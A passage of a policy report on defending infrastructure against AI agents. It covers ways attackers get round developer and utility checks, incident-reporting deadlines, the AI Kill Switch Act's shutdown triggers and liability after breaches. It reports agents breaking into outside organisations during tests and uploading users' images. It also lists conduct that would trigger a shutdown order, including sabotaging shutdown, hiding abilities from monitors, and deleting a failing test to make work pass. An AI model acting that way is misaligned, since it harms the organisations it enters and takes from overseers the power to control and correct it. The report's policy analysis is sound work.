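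NCSC presents its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, although it calls basic traffic filters the minimum between zones. It treats outdated equipment as untrusted and the network barriers around it as temporary. But many plants will depend on those barriers for years because they can't replace their controllers quickly.

The table shows what each checkpoint can and can't do. The last column gives the general legal position in the US, where courts have decided little about agents so far.

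| Checkpoint | What it can check | What it misses | Who pays | Who is liable if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | The text of requests and answers | Who owns the target; models run elsewhere | Developer; wrongly blocked customers lose time | Unsettled; OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for staying within approved uses |
| Customer checks | Identity, payment and amount of use | False promises; stolen accounts | Developer or host, and the customer | Mostly a matter of contract |
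| Signed identification | Which company's agent is visiting | The customer behind it; unsigned agents | The agent's company and the website | Unsettled |
| Gateway and one-way links | The login and the direction of traffic | Misuse of a valid login at the gateway | Utility, and so its customers | Usually the utility; the supplier if the contract provides for it |
| Approved lists and command filters | Which device is sending, and what command | Whether a permitted change is wise | Utility, and so its customers | Usually the utility |
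| Confirmation at the device | The exact change | A careless approval | Utility, in staff time | Usually the utility |

Utilities pay for the most effective barriers, even though part of the danger comes from products that developers sell. That is a fair argument for having developers help pay, perhaps through a fee, to equip small utilities.

### Four ways around the checks

An attacker with stolen credentials can log in to the gateway as one of the utility's engineers. Developers' checks on new customers don't help, because the attacker isn't opening an account with the developer. Phishing-resistant logins make the theft harder. If it succeeds, command filters and confirmation at the device can still block the attacker's changes.

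Employees may run unapproved agents under their own logins. The developer's classifiers will probably allow these agents' requests because the requests look like ordinary work. The plant's approved list can stop such an agent if the employee's computer has no permission to contact the controllers.

An attacker who takes over a supplier's systems can use the supplier's legitimate remote connection to get into the plant. Opening the connection only for scheduled work limits the time an intruder has, and the gateway can restrict it to the equipment the supplier services.

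Finally, an attacker can run an open-weight model privately, where no developer can refuse the request and no host can check the customer. The utility's barriers still work just as well, because they don't depend on which model produced the command.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers and hosts together stopped 95% of the hostile requests they received, but a third of attackers ran models privately. About 37% of attacks would still get past them (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.05). Even perfect classifiers would lower that figure only to 33%.

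A legal ban on letting agents operate infrastructure controls is useful because it can stop a utility's managers from taking a foolish risk, but it won't stop hostile or runaway agents. Protection against those depends on the barriers the utility runs itself, so a law that limits agents in infrastructure should require those barriers as well as a permission table. Checks by developers and hosts are still worthwhile because they make attacks harder for thousands of utilities at once, including those with almost no defences.

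### How ready operators are

Many operators lack basic protection. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had never changed default passwords, or used one login for all staff. The figure covers only inspected systems, so it may not represent the whole country.

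In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general reported on a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems that covered only what was visible from the internet. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people. It couldn't detect shared logins or missing barriers inside a plant, so the true number of weak systems was probably higher.

Hospitals have a similar problem with old equipment. In a 2023 study by the US health department, 96% of hospitals reported using software that had known flaws and that its makers no longer supported. An infusion pump or scanner may work well for years after its software becomes unsafe to connect to a network.

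These figures are two to three years old, and some operators will have improved their security since. But the figures predate agents that can attack many small targets with little effort, so an operator that is no better protected than it was in 2024 is now in more danger.

The government has also had trouble requiring improvements. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. A new mandate would need clear authority from Congress to avoid the same result.

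CISA offers operators free scans and advice, but it now has fewer people to provide them. Press reports in 2025 said it had lost about 1,000 staff, close to a third of the agency. In November 2026, according to MeriTalk, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027, an increase of $77 million, or about 3%. The proposal includes more than $60 million to hire staff for critical positions and calls for a cybersecurity adviser in every state and territory.

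One adviser per state would be far too few to help each operator directly. The US has about 50,000 community water systems. With one adviser for each state, the District of Columbia and five territories, each of the 56 advisers would have roughly 900 water systems to cover, in addition to hospitals. The proposal also sets aside at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests, but that money is for civilian federal agencies.

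A mandate would therefore have to start with what small operators can manage. NCSC advises organisations with limited resources to prioritise by how important each system is, whether it has a fail-safe, how long a change would take and who is likely to attack. For most small water utilities, that probably means changing default passwords and disconnecting controllers from the internet within months. One-way links and new gateways could follow over several years, with grants for utilities that can't pay for them.

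## Reporting, shutdown orders and liability after a breach

Some attacks will get past even good barriers. Once an agent has broken into a system, or a thief has copied a model's weights, the victims need a warning, the authorities may need to stop the model, and somebody has to pay for the damage. US law only partly covers warnings, and it handles shutdowns and liability largely through rules written for human hackers, faulty products and exports.

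### Who must report, and how quickly

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January. Illinois' law also requires incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it.

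Infrastructure operators report under separate rules, which are usually faster:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
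| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU, NIS2 | Operators | Significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| US, CIRCIA (2022), which takes effect through a CISA rule | Operators | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours |
| US grid standards | Grid companies | Attacks that compromise or disrupt important systems | 1 hour |
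| US bank regulators | Banks | Incidents that seriously disrupt services | 36 hours |

The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadlines. In California, a developer has to report unauthorised access to its model weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any model that deceives it to get around controls in a way that clearly raises such a risk. If a spy copied the weights of even the best model, the developer would therefore have no duty to tell California until someone was hurt. New York's amended law closely follows California's, so it probably has the same gap.

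The Medicare case shows how little these rules might achieve. OpenAI learned in August of a breach at Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it learned of the breach on 26 August or later, and would have missed the 72-hour and five-day deadlines either way. But the 15-day deadline did not apply if nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive OpenAI in the way California's law describes. CIRCIA would not have required OpenAI to report the breach either, because it puts that duty on the operator that suffers the attack.

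A rule that relies on victims to report breaches works only if they notice them, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not. In such cases the developer may be the only one who knows, yet under SB 53 the developer's report goes to a state office rather than to the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, which benefits companies that don't look for them. Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August, so even a one-hour deadline would have left the victim uninformed for seven months. A reporting duty therefore depends on the logs and live monitoring in the agent baseline.

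A better rule would require a developer to warn an organisation within 24 hours of finding that an agent had probably entered that organisation's systems without permission. The developer would send the regulator a short notice within 72 hours and a full account a month later. It would also have to report any theft of model weights, even if the theft had not yet hurt anyone.

ITWeb reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, while a public database in Vienna lists only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since one entry can cover many cases, but they suggest that most incidents never reach the public record. Developers could report minor incidents together every quarter to address the usual objection that trivial reports would overwhelm officials.

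### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, priced at current US cloud rates. To be covered, the company would also have to run the system, offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

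The systems covered by a dollar threshold change with the price of computing. If cloud prices halved, a system that had needed $150 million of computing would cost only $75 million and could fall outside the law. The department would have to update its definitions every year and could correct for this then.

Each covered company would need to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. CISA, part of the department, would have 90 days from enactment to write this rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build the shutdown function before seeing the standards.

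The department could issue an order once it determined that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
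- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining access to its own weights.

The last of these is extremely broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so the company would have to report it within 15 days. A shutdown order must be proportionate, which should prevent one over a deleted test, but the department would have wide discretion.

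The list is also too narrow because it covers only what the AI system does. If a human spy steals the weights, that doesn't count as a covered incident. Even if it did, a shutdown order would do little good, since the developer can't switch off the thief's copy.

The bill excludes structured testing, and therefore the attack on Hugging Face, probably because it was written before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before that disclosure. Congress could fix the gap by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their test environment.

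A company that received an order would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where possible. Government inspectors would then check that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

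Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take almost seven years to reach that point, so the fine would be weakest against the largest developers.

### Other emergency powers

The Kill Switch Act lets the government act only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let it act earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are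 lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

The SAFE AI Act draft also gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers. It covers internal use, so it would fit incidents like the one at Hugging Face better than Lieu's bill would.

Anthropic's draft requires a federal judge's order for a shutdown. Before the case reached court, an outside evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, Business Today reports. That is too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread within hours. Congress could keep the requirement for a judge's order and make the evaluator report immediately.

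As with a release of open weights, the government should act first when an agent is already attacking outsiders, and a court should review the order within days. Waiting three days could give the agent time to break into dozens of organisations, while a mistaken halt of the same length would cost money.

The government has already halted models without any of these laws. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it 19 days later, on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, contends in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it has not specified.

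Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, suggesting he would not sign a new law. The June halt supports his view to the extent that officials could act quickly. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor basis for deciding when a model is too dangerous for an American hospital to use. A statute could at least set out the grounds for a halt and how to appeal it.

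### Does a stop function create a weak point?

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the required stop function a backdoor. The NSA developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with guaranteed government access, in 1993, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The article argues that a stop function would similarly build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems that come to depend on AI agents, and that attackers who reached it could take all those services down together.

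The analogy is only partly right, as the article acknowledges, because the chip exposed private messages while a stop function threatens availability. The bill also differs from the chip because officials would send an order for the company's own staff to carry out, and the government would not get a key or a remote control.

Developers can already stop their hosted models because the models run on computers they control or rent, and Anthropic did so in June. The bill would require them to keep that ability working, which creates little new danger if they protect it properly. A shutdown command should need two people's approval, and the company should be able to stop one model or cut off one group of users without stopping everything. Supporters also argue that controls make people willing to adopt a technology. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network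 in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The objection about foreign customers is harder to answer. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" after the White House abruptly restricted new models. A law with published triggers would be more predictable than such restrictions. But it would also confirm that Washington has the power to impose them, so it would do little to reassure a foreign government worried about depending on the US.

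The article's best point is about dependence, although it applies with or without the bill. Any service that can't run without one particular model already has a single point of failure, because a power failure, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy can take that model offline.

### What happens to a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses one hosted model to sort patients' messages by urgency, draft discharge notes, flag abnormal lab results and rebook appointments. On a weekday afternoon, the developer shuts the model down to comply with a government order.

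The greatest danger in the first hour is that staff don't notice the model has stopped, because an empty list of abnormal results could also mean that every patient is well. The software should therefore show a clear warning and send all unsorted results to a person.

Staff next have to deal with the jobs the agent left half-finished. For example, it may have cancelled 40 appointments and rebooked only 25, leaving 15 patients without one. Staff can find those patients only if the hospital keeps its own log of the agent's actions, because the developer's systems may be unavailable.

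If the model sorts 1,200 messages a day and a nurse needs two minutes for each, the hospital needs 40 extra hours of nursing a day during a halt, or five eight-hour shifts. A 19-day halt would require 760 hours. The hospital could postpone the discharge notes for a while, but it can't delay a message about chest pain.

Nearby hospitals may have lost the same model at the same time and be unable to lend staff. Something similar happened in February 2024, when a cyberattack shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care.

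The Kill Switch Act has useful tools for limiting this harm. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown. These measures include slowing a model down, disabling one ability, and moving services to a backup or an earlier version. If the danger was the model's skill at hacking, an order might cut off its tools but let it keep sorting messages.

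An earlier version would help only if the hospital had tested it. Staff could run 200 old messages through both versions every few months and compare the results. They would also need regular practice at sorting messages by hand, just as water utility staff need to work some shifts without their agent.

The bill includes no compensation for customers, and contracts often excuse suppliers who obey a government order, so the hospital would probably bear the cost. Regulators should require a tested fallback before a hospital relies on a model for urgent work, because the department can't safely order a halt if patients will die as a result.

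### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover reckless or accidental damage, but the access must still be intentional.

Prosecutors cannot charge a model. A company can be guilty through its employees, but only if an employee had the necessary intent. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into practice machines, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face. Victims can sue under the same law, but they also have to show that somebody violated it.

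If staff learn that an agent is inside someone else's network and let it continue, however, a prosecutor could argue that they adopted the intrusion as their own. The law is clearest for a person who directs an agent at a target, because using an agent doesn't remove the person's intent.

Congress could make it an offence to recklessly run an agent without basic isolation. Some people want to go further. Representative Ro Khanna has called for criminal penalties for AI companies, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Arthur Goldstuck of the research firm World Wide Worx told ITWeb that guardrails only work if they carry serious consequences such as jail.

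Threatening employees with prison might make companies more careful, but it could also make them less honest. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records and then published them, and an engineer who risked prison would have a strong reason not to look. A criminal offence would work better if it applied mainly to people who hid a breach or ignored an order, and if people who reported a breach promptly were treated more leniently.

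### Negligence

To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused damage that the law recognises. The victim doesn't have to show that the developer intended the harm.

One traditional test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A company is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

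Suppose live monitoring costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, and a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. The expected benefit is 0.04 × $10 million, or $400,000, so a reasonable company would pay for the monitoring.

Hugging Face could cite the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It could also cite OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could reply that, before it resumed the tests, it revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. A court would have to decide whether those steps were enough, and official advice such as NIST's October practices would help courts judge later cases.

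The type of damage may be a bigger obstacle to compensation, because courts in many US states usually refuse to award damages for purely financial loss in a negligence case between strangers. A patient injured by a wrong prescription can claim, but a company that spent a month of staff time rebuilding its servers may get nothing. Purely financial loss of this kind is the most likely result of an agent's intrusion.

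If criminals used stolen model weights to attack a hospital, the developer would argue that the criminals caused the harm. That defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and developers have published safety policies that warn of this kind of theft. The hospital would still have to prove which model the criminals used, which may be impossible.

### Proposals for new liability rules

Several proposals would make developers easier to sue. The SAFE AI Act draft includes developer liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow federal lawsuits when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act One Pager*. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), has separate sections for developers and for the businesses that deploy their systems. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha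 Blackburn would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Product liability law works well when a hospital has bought a defective agent. It fits the incidents of 2026 less well, because several of the models involved were research models that nobody had sold. A law meant to help the victims of those incidents would have to cover testing and internal use as well as products.

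The bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating might have the government enforce a duty of care. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products, Reuters reported. The government could enforce such a duty before anyone got hurt, while victims can sue only afterward. But a regulator friendly to the industry might never demand the proof, so victims should be able to sue as well.

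Congress could also impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for damage from its agents' break-ins even if it had been careful. This is attractive for dangerous tests because the victims had no say in them and the developer is best placed to prevent the harm. Victims also wouldn't have to argue over what counts as reasonable care. The main drawback is that strict liability might discourage useful safety testing, but developers that can't afford the damage from a poorly isolated test should improve the isolation.

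No form of liability can undo a theft of model weights or fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe. A company that caused $100 billion of damage would probably go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Liability is therefore a useful addition to minimum security standards but can't replace them.

### The investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving the company and its models. According to ITWeb, he says developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyber attacks", during testing as well as after release. No court has yet settled whether existing law imposes that responsibility. SB 53's narrow triggers may not cover the incidents, so he may have to rely on more general laws.

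The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. The law it enforces fits these cases better than the hacking statute, because a practice can be unfair or deceptive without any intent to harm. The FTC could, for instance, compare a company's public promises about security with what its staff did. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

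A Senate inquiry into OpenAI began under the outgoing Republican majority, so its future depends partly on the chairs who take over in January. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Congress will issue many subpoenas. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which may lead to more state cases. More than 20 state attorneys general, including Bonta, have urged Congress to regulate large AI models.

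A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law. These inquiries could be valuable even if no penalty follows, because METR and Redwood had only limited access to OpenAI's records and an attorney general can demand the rest. That includes the internal messages that would show who knew about the agents' behaviour and when.
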